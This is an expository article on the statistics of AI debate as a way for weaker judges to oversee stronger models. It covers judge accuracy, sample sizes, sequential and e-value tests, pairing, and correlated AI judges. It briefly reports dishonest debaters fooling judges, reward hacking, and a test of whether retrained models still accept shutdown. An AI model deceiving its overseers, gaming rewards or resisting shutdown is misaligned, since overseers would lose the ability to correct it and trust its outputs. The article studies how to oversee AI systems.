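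The judges differed more on how far apart the debaters were. In one matchup, GPT-4-Turbo choosing from 32 drafts faced GPT-3.5-Turbo choosing from eight. The stronger debater won 82% of the time when GPT-4-Turbo judged, 75% when Claude 2.1 did and 70% when GPT-3.5-Turbo did. All three judges ranked the same three debaters at the top and the same four at the bottom, but they disagreed about the middle. Claude 2.1 choosing from 16 drafts came fourth, seventh or eighth, depending on the judge.

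Human judges may rank debaters differently from model judges. Human judges were about equally accurate with two of the weaker debaters, although model judges had rated the two 139 Elo points apart.

More recent models also differ as judges. In the 2026 study by Carro and colleagues, reading debates raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90% but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85% to 79%. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports that the AI judge supplying the training rewards became much less robust when it could not reason step by step.

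Human judges also bring prior opinions. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* describes an experiment that took these into account. The researchers surveyed 650 people and chose 68 as judges, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half who believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks did not work. All 68 judged consultancies on factual claims, for example that homemade masks block fewer particles than surgical ones. Then 51 of them judged three-round debates between two copies of GPT-4o, in which the judges could ask questions. After the researchers removed incomplete or rushed sessions, 448 consultancies and 448 debates remained.

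Judges marked each claim true or false before and after a debate or consultancy. Debate raised their accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1% (interval about 66% to 74%), while consultancy lowered it slightly, from 61.4% to 60.0%. The percentages reported for each group imply that judges changed their minds in 117 debates, 74 times from wrong to right and 43 times from right to wrong. The net gain from debate was 6.9 points, with an interval of about 2 to 12.

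The researchers also measured how well the judges' confidence matched their accuracy, using the *Brier score*, the average squared gap between the stated confidence and the outcome. A correct verdict counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so lower scores are better. The judges scored 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy. Stating 50% confidence every time would have scored 0.25, better than the judges did after consultancy. Stating 70% every time would have scored 0.21 after debate, also better than the judges did. Debate made the judges less overconfident, but their confidence was still a poor guide to which verdicts to trust.

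Two judges can be equally accurate and still disagree often. When GPT-4o judged the same claims after a debate, it was right 69.8% of the time, almost exactly as often as the human judges, but it reached the same verdict as the human in only 67.9% of cases. Replacing the human judges with GPT-4o would therefore have reversed about a third of the verdicts.

### What the debaters happen to write

A debater can produce a strong argument on one attempt and a weak one on the next. The tournament of Khan and colleagues gives an indirect measure of this variation. GPT-3.5-Turbo using the best of 16 drafts beat a copy of itself using a single draft in 77% of debates (interval 74% to 81%). With the best of four drafts, it won 62% (58% to 66%). Both figures would have been close to 50% if all its drafts had been equally persuasive.

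The single-draft version used a lower randomness setting, which may explain part of the advantage. Even so, luck in drafting appears large enough to decide many contests between debaters of similar skill.

The human judges' mistakes support this. Khan and colleagues read every transcript that had led a judge to the wrong answer, including just under 60 from debates, and noted one or more causes for each. In 67% of the failed debates, the debater with the correct answer had chosen its quotations badly, often overlooking a decisive passage. In 26%, the correct answer was hard to demonstrate with quotations at all. Judges had misread the debate or missed key evidence in 25%, and had selected the wrong answer by accident in 4%.

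Many of these verdicts might have been different if the debater had found the right passage, even with the same question, judge and models. Repeating the debate gives the debater another chance to find it, whereas asking a second judge to read the same transcript does not.

### When checking facts makes the judge worse

*Limited verification can hurt debate oversight*, a 2026 experiment, found that letting the judge check a few of the debaters' claims made verdicts less reliable.

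A language model invented three fictional continents, each with a page of political and historical detail, and wrote 106 questions about them. One question was whether a blockade that cut off a country's tin supply strengthened or weakened its economy. Two copies of the language model Llama 3.3 70B read the description and debated each question three times, one defending the correct answer and the other a plausible wrong one. The judge could not see the description, but it could submit a limited number of factual claims to another model, which reported whether the description supported, contradicted or did not address each one.

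The same 70-billion-parameter model and a smaller 8-billion-parameter model each judged all 318 debates. The table shows how often the debater with the wrong answer won.

| Checks allowed | Large judge | Small judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 8.8% | 21.4% |
| 2 | 9.4% | 26.1% |
| 5 | 5.3% | 23.0% |

The interval for the large judge's error rate is about 1% to 4% without checks and about 7% to 13% with two checks.

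The author read the debates that a judge had decided correctly without checks but incorrectly with them, and found two main causes of these errors. In about 60% of the large judge's cases, the judge checked a true or roughly true statement by the honest debater, and the fact-checker wrongly rejected it. For example, one judge asked whether the text said that a penalty had been paid "without dispute". The text recorded the payment and mentioned no dispute, but the fact-checker answered no. In about 80% of the small judge's cases, the judge confirmed a true but irrelevant statement by the dishonest debater, and then trusted that debater on the main question.

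The first cause is largely a fault in the fact-checker, and a better fact-checker might remove it. The second could also affect human judges, who may give claims too much weight when they check only one or two. In both cases, the check adds a new source of error, which can outweigh what the judge learns from it.

The large judge made no mistakes with 20 checks, but it judged only 39 debates under that condition, so the interval for its error rate runs from 0% to 9%. With no checks, it erred 1.9% of the time, and a judge with that error rate would make no mistakes in 39 debates almost half the time. The experiment therefore suggests that many checks are better than one or two, but it can't show that they are better than none.

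### Which differences would appear again?

For some of these comparisons, the table gives the estimated chance that repeating the experiment at the same size would find a difference in the same direction that is significant at the 5% level. The estimates assume that the true difference equals the measured one and that the debates are independent.

| Comparison | Difference in accuracy | 95% interval | Chance of finding it again |
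|---|---|---|---|
| Debate over consultancy, COVID-19 claims, all judges | 10 points | 4 to 16 | 89% |
| The same, judges with mainstream beliefs | 15 points | 6 to 24 | 93% |
| The same, sceptical judges | 5 points | −4 to 14 | 18% |
| No checks over two checks, large judge | 7.5 points | 4 to 11 | 99% |
| No checks over two checks, small judge | 7.5 points | 1 to 14 | 63% |

The same calculation works from a published p-value. Khan and colleagues report that debate beat consultancy with p = 0.001 when human judges only read the transcript, which gives a 91% chance that a repeat would also reach significance. When the judges could also ask questions, the p-value was 0.048 and the chance is only 51%, because a result that barely reaches significance has about an even chance of reaching it again.

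These chances are probably too high. Researchers tend to publish and emphasise large differences, some of which are large partly by luck. Debates on the same question also resemble each other. If the three debates on each fictional-world question count as one, the chance falls from 99% to 67% for the large judge and from 63% to 26% for the small one.

In the COVID-19 experiment, the researchers chose the 51 debate judges from the 68 consultancy judges for their thoughtful engagement and clear reasoning, and those judges had already had practice. Some of debate's 10-point advantage may therefore come from the judges' selection and practice, although their accuracy before the debates was only about two points higher than before the consultancies. A repeat that randomly assigned judges to debate or consultancy might find a smaller gap. The apparent difference in how much debate helped mainstream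 and sceptical judges is also uncertain, because the study's test for it gave p = 0.13.

Repeating an experiment gives the best evidence that a difference lasts. Before their main test, Khan and colleagues ran seven smaller experiments with the human judges, using new questions each time and changing the prompts, argument lengths and debater models. Across all eight experiments, when judges only read the debate, their accuracy stayed between 86% and 92%, and debate beat consultancy in every experiment that included both. The judges and the type of story stayed the same throughout, so these repeats show that the result holds for new questions of the same kind, but not for other judges or subjects.

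## How many contests does it take to show that one side is better?

Suppose a debater wins five contests out of five against the same opponent. If the two were equally strong, all 32 possible sequences of results would be equally likely, and 2 of them would be a sweep by one debater or the other. The two-sided p-value, which counts a sweep by either debater, is therefore 0.0625, just above the usual limit of 0.05. Six wins out of six give 2 in 64, or 0.031, which is below the limit. A debater who loses once needs eight wins out of nine to get below it, and one who loses twice needs ten out of twelve.

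Such lopsided results are decent evidence, but short series seldom produce them. A debater with a 60% chance of winning each contest wins all six only 4.7% of the time, and one with an 80% chance does so 26% of the time. Failing to win all six is therefore very weak evidence about whether the debater is better.

### Choosing the number in advance

Let *p* be the stronger side's win probability. To have an 80% chance of detecting that *p* differs from one half, with a 5% risk of a false alarm if it doesn't, an experimenter needs about

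*n* = ( 1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √( *p* × (1 − *p*) ) )² / ( *p* − 0.5 )²

independent contests. The first term in the numerator sets how far the win rate must be from 50% to count as significant. The second adds a margin for bad luck, so that the stronger side still clears that limit in four series out of five. For *p* = 0.60, the numerator is (0.98 + 0.84 × 0.49)², or about 1.94. Dividing by 0.1² gives 194 contests.

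| Win probability | Elo gap | Contests for 80% power | Contests for 95% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 7 | 19,600 | 32,500 |
| 55% | 35 | 783 | 1,294 |
| 60% | 70 | 194 | 319 |
| 70% | 147 | 47 | 76 |
| 80% | 241 | 20 | 30 |

Halving the edge (the distance from 50%) roughly quadruples the number of contests needed, because the edge has to be about 2.8 standard errors and halving the standard error takes four times as many contests. For small edges, the formula gives about 2 divided by the square of the edge.

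The formula requires *p*, which is what the experimenter is trying to find out, so experimenters usually put in the value for the smallest edge that would matter. Carro and colleagues (2025) ran 290 debates for each pair of models. If the debates were independent, that would give 80% power to detect a win probability of 58%, but only 40% power at 55%, which is equivalent to a gap of about 35 Elo points. A pair that shows no significant difference after 290 debates could easily be that far apart.

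### Best-of-seven

Sports leagues often use a short series to decide which side is better. A side with a 55% chance of winning each game wins a best-of-seven series only 61% of the time. The series would have to be about 269 games long for the better side to win it 95% of the time.

That is far fewer than the 783 in the table because the question is easier. A series organiser assumes that one side is better and names whichever finishes ahead, even by a single game. An experimenter who also has to rule out that the two sides are equal would want a lead of about 35 after 269 games.

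The score gives more information than the winner alone. Suppose one side wins 55% of games, but nobody knows which side. A 4–0 result raises the probability that the winner is the better side from 50% to 69%. A 4–3 result raises it only to 55%, the same as a single game would.

Lopez, Matthews and Baumer (2017), in *How often does the best team win?*, estimated real win probabilities for the four main North American sports leagues from about a decade of betting odds, which matched how often teams actually won. They then simulated games between randomly chosen teams at a neutral venue. The table shows their median estimate of the chance that the better team wins one game, and what it implies for longer series.

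| League | One game | Best-of-seven | Games needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basketball (NBA) | 67% | 83% | 23 |
| American football (NFL) | 64% | 78% | 33 |
| Ice hockey (NHL) | 57% | 65% | 137 |
| Baseball (MLB) | 56% | 63% | 187 |

Lopez and colleagues estimate that baseball's playoff series would need to be about 75 games long to favour the stronger teams as much as basketball's do. Even a full season often fails to identify the best team, because that team has to finish ahead of every other team. *Randomness in Competitions* (2012) estimates a 31% chance that the strongest baseball team ends a 162-game season with the best record.

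The figure for ice hockey is close to the 57.6% judge accuracy that Carro and colleagues measured in 2026 after debates on unfamiliar science. A judge of one such debate is about as likely to pick the right answer as the better hockey team is to win a single game.

### The trouble with checking after every contest

When contests are expensive, researchers are tempted to stop as soon as the results so far are significant. Bhardwaj (2026) estimates in *AgentAssay* that detecting a ten-point drop in an AI agent's success rate takes around 100 runs per scenario. At $5 to $15 per run, checking 50 scenarios would cost $25,000 to $75,000 every time the developer changes the agent.

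An ordinary significance test is valid only if the experimenter checks the result once. Suppose two debaters are equally strong, and an experimenter calculates the exact p-value after every contest and stops as soon as it is 5% or less. The experimenter has an 11% chance of declaring a winner within 20 contests, and about a 17% chance within 50. The chance grows because the p-value could fall to 5% by luck after any contest, and the experimenter then stops before later results can raise it again. As Zhou, Vossler and colleagues point out in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026), a false verdict is certain if there is no limit on the number of contests.

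Adding contests after a disappointing result causes the same problem. An experimenter who finds p = 0.08 after 50 contests can't run 50 more and apply the same test to all 100, because they would have stopped at 50 if they had found p = 0.04. Confidence intervals also lose their guarantee when the experimenter uses the results to decide when to stop, according to *Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026).

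In *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?*, Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025) repeated Barnard's test, a standard way to compare two success rates, as trials came in from simulated comparisons of robot control programs. The false positive rate rose above the 5% limit that the test is supposed to guarantee.

### Wald's sequential test

In 1945 the statistician Abraham Wald published the *sequential probability ratio test* (SPRT), which allows checking the results after every contest. It works as follows when one of two sides, A and B, wins 60% of contests and we want to know which.

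1. The experimenter states two hypotheses: A's win probability is 0.6, or it is 0.4.
2. The experimenter chooses the acceptable risk of error, here 5% either way, and turns it into two limits for the likelihood ratio: 0.95 / 0.05 = 19, and 1/19.
3. The likelihood ratio starts at 1. Each win for A multiplies it by 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5, and each loss divides it by 1.5.
4. The test ends when the ratio reaches 19 or more, in favour of A, or 1/19 or less, in favour of B.

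A lead of seven wins gives a ratio of 17 and a lead of eight gives 26, so the test stops when either side leads by eight. The actual risk of error is then 3.8%, a little below the 5% requested.

The test takes 37 contests on average, the same number it took to settle an answer with a judge who is right 60% of the time. A fixed-length series needs about 65 contests for a 5% risk of error. Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz later proved that no test with the same error rates needs fewer contests on average when either of the two hypotheses is true.

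The saving holds only on average. About one test in eight runs past 65 contests, so an experimenter who can run at most 65 would sometimes have to stop without reaching a conclusion.

Both hypotheses may also be wrong. The next table shows the results of applying the same rule, a lead of eight, when A's real win probability matches neither hypothesis.

| A's real win probability | Average contests | Chance that the test favours A |
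|---|---|---|
| 50% | 64 | 50% |
| 55% | 53 | 83% |
| 60% | 37 | 96% |
| 70% | 20 | 99.9% |

The number of contests this test needs depends on how far apart the sides are, whereas a fixed sample is set in advance. But the test always ends with a winner, even when the sides are equal, because "no difference" isn't one of its hypotheses. To include it, the experimenter can test a win probability of 0.5 against 0.6. These hypotheses are harder to tell apart, and with a 5% risk of each kind of error, the test takes around 135 contests on average, compared with about 265 for a fixed sample.

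### How chess programmers use it

Chess engine programmers rely on sequential tests because most of their improvements are tiny. The open-source engine Stockfish has a testing system, Fishtest, in which volunteers' computers play the current version against a modified one. According to Stockfish's *Fishtest Mathematics*, Fishtest uses a generalized SPRT, which estimates from the games played any unknown quantities, such as the share of draws.

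Hypotheses chosen to detect tiny improvements are inefficient for detecting large ones. If the two hypotheses are win probabilities of 50.5% and 49.5%, a win multiplies the likelihood ratio by only 1.02. The engine would have to win 148 games in a row before the ratio reached 19, although a much shorter streak would clearly show which engine was better.

A developer of the chess engine Komodo matched it against itself, with one copy searching eight half-moves ahead and the other seven. The test used Stockfish's settings at the time and stopped only after 273 games, with 149 wins, 30 losses and 94 draws. In the forum discussion *sprt and margin of error*, Linscott replied that the settings were meant for small improvements, and that someone expecting a gap of 60 or 70 Elo points would choose others.

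### Tests that can stop at any time

Wald's test still requires the experimenter to fix the stopping limits beforehand. Newer methods based on *e-values* remove that requirement. They treat a test as a series of bets against the hypothesis the experimenter hopes to reject.

Suppose the hypothesis is that A wins no more than half of its contests. A sceptic starts with one unit of money and bets a fifth of the current total on A in each contest at even odds. A win multiplies the total by 1.2 and a loss multiplies it by 0.8. If the hypothesis is true, the bets can't make money on average, however long the sceptic plays. By Ville's inequality, the chance that the total ever reaches 20 units is then at most 1 in 20. If it does reach 20, the sceptic can reject the hypothesis at the 5% level, however many contests were originally planned. The running total is an *e-process*, and its value when the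 sceptic stops is an e-value.

If A really wins 60% of contests, the logarithm of the e-process grows by an average of 0.020 nats per contest, so the e-process takes about 150 contests to reach 20 times its starting value. The corresponding one-sided test with a fixed number of contests needs 153 for 80% power. The e-process has no fixed end, so it would eventually detect A's advantage with certainty if the contests could continue indefinitely.

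How fast the money grows depends on the stake. A sceptic who bets everything each time passes 20 units after five straight wins, but has nothing left after a single loss. One who bets a fifth of their money each time needs 17 straight wins to pass 20. *Martingale Doppelgänger-Eval* (2026), which tests whether AI models understand price charts, adjusts the stake to the results so far. The test is designed to remain valid when a run ends because "the budget ran out", as often happens with paid access to models.

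E-values from successive experiments can also be multiplied, as *Optimal Rates for Differentially Private Hypothesis Testing with E-values* (2026) explains. If one laboratory stops with an e-value of 8 and another then tests the same hypothesis and gets 3, their product, 24, is enough to reject the hypothesis at the 5% level, although neither result was enough alone.

Zhou and colleagues apply the idea to an auditor who looks for an AI system's weak spots and chooses each new test case based on the earlier ones. The auditor tries to refute the hypothesis that the system reaches a minimum accuracy in every group that makes up at least 5% of cases. The auditor bets that one group falls short, checks a case from it, and then decides where to bet next.

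Researchers tested an automated auditor on a language-model system that extracts facts about patients' lives, such as housing and substance use, from clinical notes. The system agreed with human readers 88% of the time overall, but its accuracy ranged from 58% to 100% across the 28 categories. The minimum acceptable accuracy was 83%, so a random sample of all cases would have made the system look acceptable. The auditor learned to concentrate on the weak categories.

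In the experiments, some audits reached a conclusion after as few as 20 cases. This is possible when the auditor bets on the right category. If the auditor correctly guesses that a category has 58% accuracy, each error multiplies the money by 0.42 / 0.17, or 2.5, and each correct answer multiplies it by 0.58 / 0.83, or 0.7. The average gain is 0.17 nats per case, enough to reach 20 units in about 17 cases. An auditor who doesn't know where to look needs many more cases to search.

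Being free to stop at any time makes it harder to detect a difference between closely matched contestants. Snyder and colleagues compared an e-value method, which allows this freedom, with two methods that require a maximum number of trials in advance, including their own. In simulations with a maximum of 500 trials per program, the e-value method was noticeably less likely than theirs to detect a ten-point difference between two success rates near 50%.

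The choice of method hardly mattered when the difference was large. Two versions of a robot program for folding a towel succeeded in 56% and 92% of their 50 trials, and any of the methods would have shown which was better after 17 to 23 trials per version. Two other comparisons tested programs that put a carrot on a plate, with success rates of 59% against 68% and 68% against 76%. None of the methods could show which program was better after 100 trials of each. By the standard formula for comparing two success rates, an 80% chance of detecting differences of that size requires about 450 to 500 trials per program, so no stopping rule could be expected to find them in 100.

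### Giving both systems the same questions

Reducing noise makes it possible to detect small differences with fewer contests. If two systems answer different questions, one may score higher because it had easier ones. If they answer the same questions, the experimenter can ignore every question that both got right or both got wrong, since it favours neither. Each remaining question is like a contest that one system won.

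*McNemar's test* compares two systems using only their disagreements, which are the questions that one system answers correctly and the other doesn't. If the systems are equally good, each disagreement is equally likely to favor either one, so the experimenter can treat the disagreements as tosses of a fair coin. Suppose system A answers 150 of 200 questions correctly and system B answers 140. The strength of the evidence that A is better depends on how many disagreements produced the ten-question gap.

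| Questions on which only one system is right | A right, B wrong | B right, A wrong | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0 | 0.002 |
| 14 | 12 | 2 | 0.013 |
| 30 | 20 | 10 | 0.10 |
| 50 | 30 | 20 | 0.20 |

If the systems' mistakes were unrelated, the systems would disagree on about 80 questions, and the p-value would be roughly the same as if they had answered different questions. Pairing helps only to the extent that the same questions are hard for both systems. By Miller's formula, if two models' scores vary equally and have a correlation of 0.5, pairing halves the variance of their difference, so the experimenter needs half as many questions. The same questions are usually hard for different models, so Miller calls this reduction "free".

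The sample-size table for contests also works for disagreements. If A wins 60% of the disagreements, the experimenter needs 194 of them for 80% power. If the systems disagree on a fifth of all questions, getting 194 disagreements takes 970 questions, and A's accuracy is four points higher. If the two systems were given separate questions, detecting a four-point difference, such as 70% versus 74%, would take almost 2,000 questions for each system.

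Readers can only do this calculation if developers publish results for each question. Chandrahas (2026) used *evalci*, a software package for such comparisons, to re-examine the published scores of nine models on MMLU, a general-knowledge test with 14,042 questions. After correcting for comparisons among all 36 possible pairs, three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not significant. The smallest was 0.8 points, between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. Without the correction, a gap of that size between separate samples would have a p-value of about 0.03, so it was not significant only because of the correction. Only total scores were public, and Chandrahas notes that a paired test might have separated more of the models.

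### Pairing in debates

When two debaters argue a question and then swap answers and argue it again, the two debates also form a pair. If the correct answer wins both times, each debater has won once, so the pair gives no evidence about which debater is better. Suppose that having the correct answer gives a debater a 200-point Elo advantage, as it did with the judge with 76% accuracy, and that debater A is 35 points stronger than B. A then wins 79% of debates with the correct answer and 28% with the wrong one. If the two debates are independent, A wins both on 22% of questions, B wins both on 15%, and each wins once on the other 63%.

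A therefore wins 60% of the questions that one debater wins outright. Collecting 194 of these requires about 525 questions, or 1,050 debates. If the experimenter treated each debate as a separate contest, A's win probability would be only 53.7%, and the test would need about 1,430 debates. If the answers had been equally easy to defend, 783 debates would have been enough.

Fishtest handles chess openings in a similar way. An opening can favour one colour, so the engines play it twice, swapping colours for the second game. Fishtest scores the two games as a pair, with five possible results ranging from two losses to two wins. One win each counts the same as two draws. The Stockfish project reports that this uses substantially fewer testing resources than scoring each game separately.

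Studies of debate don't always use the pairing in their data. In *PEAR*, Feng, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a cooperative form of debate in which five copies of a model criticise one another's answers and then vote. They compared a new way of deciding who criticises whom with several older ones, using 200 questions from each of four tests, or 100 for the two commercial models. On TruthfulQA, which covers common misconceptions, the model Qwen-2.5-14B scored 89.0% with the new method and 87.5% with the best fixed arrangement, a difference of three questions in 200.

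The scores are averages of five runs, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points for the new method. But the choice of 200 questions adds a standard error of about 2.2 points, so the spread between runs greatly understates the uncertainty about new questions. A count of the questions on which the methods disagree would help, because a gap of three questions could come from a split of 3 to 0 or 23 to 20.

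The consistency of the results is more persuasive than this one gap. The new method had the highest score in all 24 combinations of six models and four tests. But the models were tested on the same questions, so the 24 results are not independent. The most cautious approach is to count each test as one contest, which gives four wins out of four and a p-value of 0.125.

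## Can more contests or more judges correct a mistaken judge?

Repeating a contest corrects a judge's random errors, which differ from one debate to the next and tend to cancel. It doesn't reduce errors shared across debates, such as when the judge misunderstands the question in every one, and it can even make the final verdict worse.

### When repetition works

The favourable case comes from theory. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2024) ask how people could check work that is far too long for them to read. In their simplest version, debater A writes out every step, debater B points to one step it claims is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. If A's conclusion is false, at least one step must be wrong and an honest B can find it, whereas sound work contains no wrong step for B to point to. The debate is "doubly efficient" because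 the honest debater needs little more effort than solving the problem takes, and the judge needs far less.

People often disagree about a single step, so the main theorem lets their answers vary at random. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' example is a literature review on whether caffeine helps students learn. One step is to decide whether a study has a clear methodological flaw. Debater A states what share of people would say it does, for example three quarters. If B objects, the judge puts the question to a sample of people. A wins if the share who see a flaw is close to three quarters, and B wins otherwise.

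The theorem assumes that the whole procedure, carried out with human answers at every step, would reach the right result more than two thirds of the time. Under that assumption, the honest side wins the debate with probability at least 3/5, however much computing power its opponent has. The guarantee is lower than two thirds because the debaters and the judge estimate what people would say, which introduces small errors.

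A 60% chance of the right verdict is not much, but a majority over many debates does better. The right side's expected lead grows in proportion to the number of debates, while the typical size of the luck grows only with its square root. After 231 debates, the expected lead is 46 wins and the typical fluctuation is about 15. *Hoeffding's inequality* turns this into a guarantee. If the right side wins each of *n* independent debates with probability *p*, the chance that the majority is wrong is at most

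exp( −2 × *n* × ( *p* − ½ )² ).

For *p* = 0.6, the upper bound on the chance of a wrong majority verdict falls below 1% at 231 debates. If the theorem guaranteed *p* = 2/3, 83 debates would be enough. The inequality overstates the number needed, which an exact calculation puts at about 130 for *p* = 0.6. Wald's sequential test, which stops when one side leads by 12, would take 59 debates on average.

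All of these figures require independent repeats, which the theorem provides by treating each human answer as a separate random draw. It also treats whatever people would say as the standard of truth. If three quarters of people wrongly see a flaw in a sound caffeine study, a debater who predicts this wins, and 231 repeats would only confirm the wrong answer. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether debate can cope with judges who answer some questions wrongly.

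The number of human answers the theorem requires is also far from practical. It does not grow with the length of the work, but it depends on a constant *K*, which measures how much the final result can change when people's answers shift slightly. For *K* = 1, the published protocol needs about 20 million human answers to settle one objection.

### When repetition makes the verdict worse

Suppose a certain kind of question fools a judge 60% of the time. Repetition then works in favour of the wrong answer.

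| Debates on the question | Majority wrong if the judge is right 60% of the time | Majority wrong if the judge is fooled 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 60% |
| 11 | 25% | 75% |
| 51 | 7% | 93% |
| 101 | 2% | 98% |
| 231 | 0.1% | 99.9% |

An experimenter who saw only the verdicts could not tell the two cases apart. In both, one side wins about 60 of 100 debates, and a significance test would correctly show that this is unlikely to be luck.

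Judge accuracy is an average over questions, so it doesn't show how many questions the judge gets wrong more often than not. For example, two judges could both be right in 76% of debates. Judge A is right 95% of the time on half of the questions and 57% on the other half. Judge B is right 90% of the time on 72% of the questions and 40% on the rest. If each question is decided by the majority of 101 independent debates, A's accuracy rises to 96% and B's falls to 73%.

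With enough repeats, accuracy approaches the share of questions on which the judge is right more than half the time. To estimate that share, experimenters have to hold several debates on each of many questions with known answers and calculate the judge's accuracy on each question separately. They can't estimate it from an overall accuracy figure alone, such as 76% or 88%.

### How many of the contests count?

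Repeated debates on the same questions also make a sample look larger than it is. The correction is the *design effect*,

1 + ( *m* − 1 ) × *r*,

where *m* is the number of contests per question and *r* is the correlation between the results of two contests on the same question. If the question makes no difference, *r* is 0. If it settles the result completely, *r* is 1. Judge B's verdicts have an *r* of about 0.28. Dividing the number of contests by the design effect gives the *effective sample size*, the number of independent contests that would carry the same information.

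If 200 debates cover 20 questions, with ten debates on each, and results on the same question have a correlation of *r* = 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7. The 200 debates then give about as much information as 54 independent ones. If one side wins 60% of them, the usual formula, which treats all 200 as independent, gives a 95% confidence interval of 53% to 67%. Using 54 instead widens the interval to 47% to 73%, which includes an even split.

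Holding more debates on the same 20 questions hardly helps. A hundred debates on each question, or 2,000 in total, would count as 65. Even an unlimited number would count as only 67, which is 20 divided by 0.3. But 200 debates on 200 different questions count as 200, provided nothing else links them.

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) separates *prediction noise*, the variation when a model answers the same question again, from *data noise*, the variation that comes from which questions were drawn. Repeating debates on the same 20 questions reduces only prediction noise. That gives a precise result for those questions, but an experimenter who wants to know how the debaters would do on new questions also has to count data noise.

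Asking the same question in different wordings adds less evidence than asking new questions. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, tests whether retraining has changed a model's behaviour, such as whether it still accepts being shut down. Each test of shutdown acceptance or self-interest uses 30 questions in six wordings, or 180 prompts. Kaplan counts the 30 questions as the independent units. If answers to different wordings of the same question had a correlation of 0.5, the 180 prompts would provide about as much evidence as 51 independent ones.

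The choice of judge can matter more than the choice of questions. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, had three AI judges rate 141 responses to hazardous requests as safe or unsafe. About 73% of the uncertainty in the overall safety score came from differences among the judges in general strictness, in their ratings of particular responses, and in their reactions to the wording of their instructions. The usual standard error omits this uncertainty because it is calculated as if the one judge in use were the only possible judge.

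In this test and another on political ideology, the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than the corrected ones. If the errors follow a normal distribution, a 95% interval built from such a standard error contains the true value only 44% to 64% of the time. Adding test items makes this worse, because it narrows the interval without moving it closer to the result other judges would have given.

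Messing also estimated that using three judges and three wordings of the instructions would cut the standard error by 49%, but would require nine times as many judgments as using one judge with one wording. Adding two more wordings and asking everything eight times would require 120 times as many judgments as the single-judge, single-wording setup, and would cut the standard error by only a further 5%.

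Whether more questions or a better judge would help more depends on the test. In Kaplan's experiments, most of the noise came from the model under test and not from the AI judge, so adding questions would gain more precision than improving the judge. Kaplan also notes that a judge's blind spots do less harm in a before-and-after comparison. If the judge makes the same mistakes about the model before and after retraining, they cancel, though the judge will miss a change that falls entirely within a blind spot. The mistakes do not cancel when the aim is to find out whether an answer is true.

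### Nine judges who count as two

The classic argument for using several judges to correct one judge's misunderstandings is *Condorcet's jury theorem* of 1785. It assumes that jurors vote independently and that each is right with the same probability. If that probability is above one half, a majority vote becomes more accurate as the jury grows, with its accuracy approaching 100%. If it is below one half, the majority becomes almost certain to be wrong as the jury grows. The arithmetic is the same as in the table above, with judges in place of debates.

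If three judges are independent and each is right with probability *p*, their majority vote is right when at least two of them are, which has probability *p*² × (3 − 2*p*). If each judge is 60% accurate, the majority vote would be right 64.8% of the time.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested how far AI judges meet the independence condition. Nine models from seven developers, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and Kohli took their majority answer as correct.

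The errors of each pair of judges had an average correlation of 0.39. The design effect for nine judges is therefore 1 + 8 × 0.39, or about 4.1, so the nine count as about 2.2 independent judges. Adding more judges of this kind could not raise that figure above 2.6. The corresponding figure for human annotators was 5.8.

The panel's majority was right 72% of the time. Independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have reached about 94%. All nine judges were wrong on 51 pairs, whereas independent errors would produce less than one such case. When the panel was unanimous, it was right 91% of the time, rather than the 99.99% that nine independent votes would imply.

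Ambiguous sentence pairs explain little of the gap between 72% and 94%, even though a third of the sample consisted of the pairs on which people disagreed most. When Kohli simulated independent judges separately for easy, middling and hard pairs, shared difficulty explained only 7% of the gap, or 13.5% with ten levels of difficulty.

The best single judge, Qwen3-32B, was right 71.8% of the time, so the other eight added almost nothing. On two similar sets of questions, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. But finding the best judge requires questions with known answers, so using one judge isn't necessarily better in practice. Cleverer ways of combining the votes didn't help much either. Even methods that used the correct answers to weight the judges closed no more than 11% of the gap.

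### Juries of people

In a 2026 study, Carro and colleagues tested human and model juries to measure the effect of mistaken beliefs that judges already hold. They collected 507 human judgments and more than 75,000 from models. Each question belonged to a broader topic, and a false belief about the topic could lead a judge to the wrong answer. For example, someone who thinks that nobody has built a reliable supersonic aircraft will probably also accept the false claim that US policy in the 1970s only funded research into them. About half of the human judges in each experiment started with the true general belief and half with the false one.

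The table shows how often people answered the debated question correctly in the experiments that asked it. For the two voting rows, the researchers sorted existing judgments into 72 groups of three, each from people who had read the same debate but never voted together. Weighted voting gives more influence to judges who report more confidence.

| Who decides | Before the debate | After the debate | After discussion |
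|---|---|---|---|
| One judge | 41.3% | 57.6% | – |
| Majority of three | 43.1% | 62.5% | – |
| Weighted vote of three | 45.8% | 65.3% | – |
| Each judge, in a group of people | 52.0% | 63.0% | 62.2% |
| Each judge, with two AI models | 50.5% | 54.3% | 57.1% |

The evidence that debate helps a single judge is fairly good. Of 92 people, 19 changed from the wrong answer to the right one and 4 changed the other way. The p-value is 0.003, or 0.028 after the study's correction for multiple comparisons. Another 89 people read a debate and then answered a different question on the same topic. They were right 58.4% of the time, with an interval of 49% to 67%, so it is unclear whether the benefit carries over to related questions.

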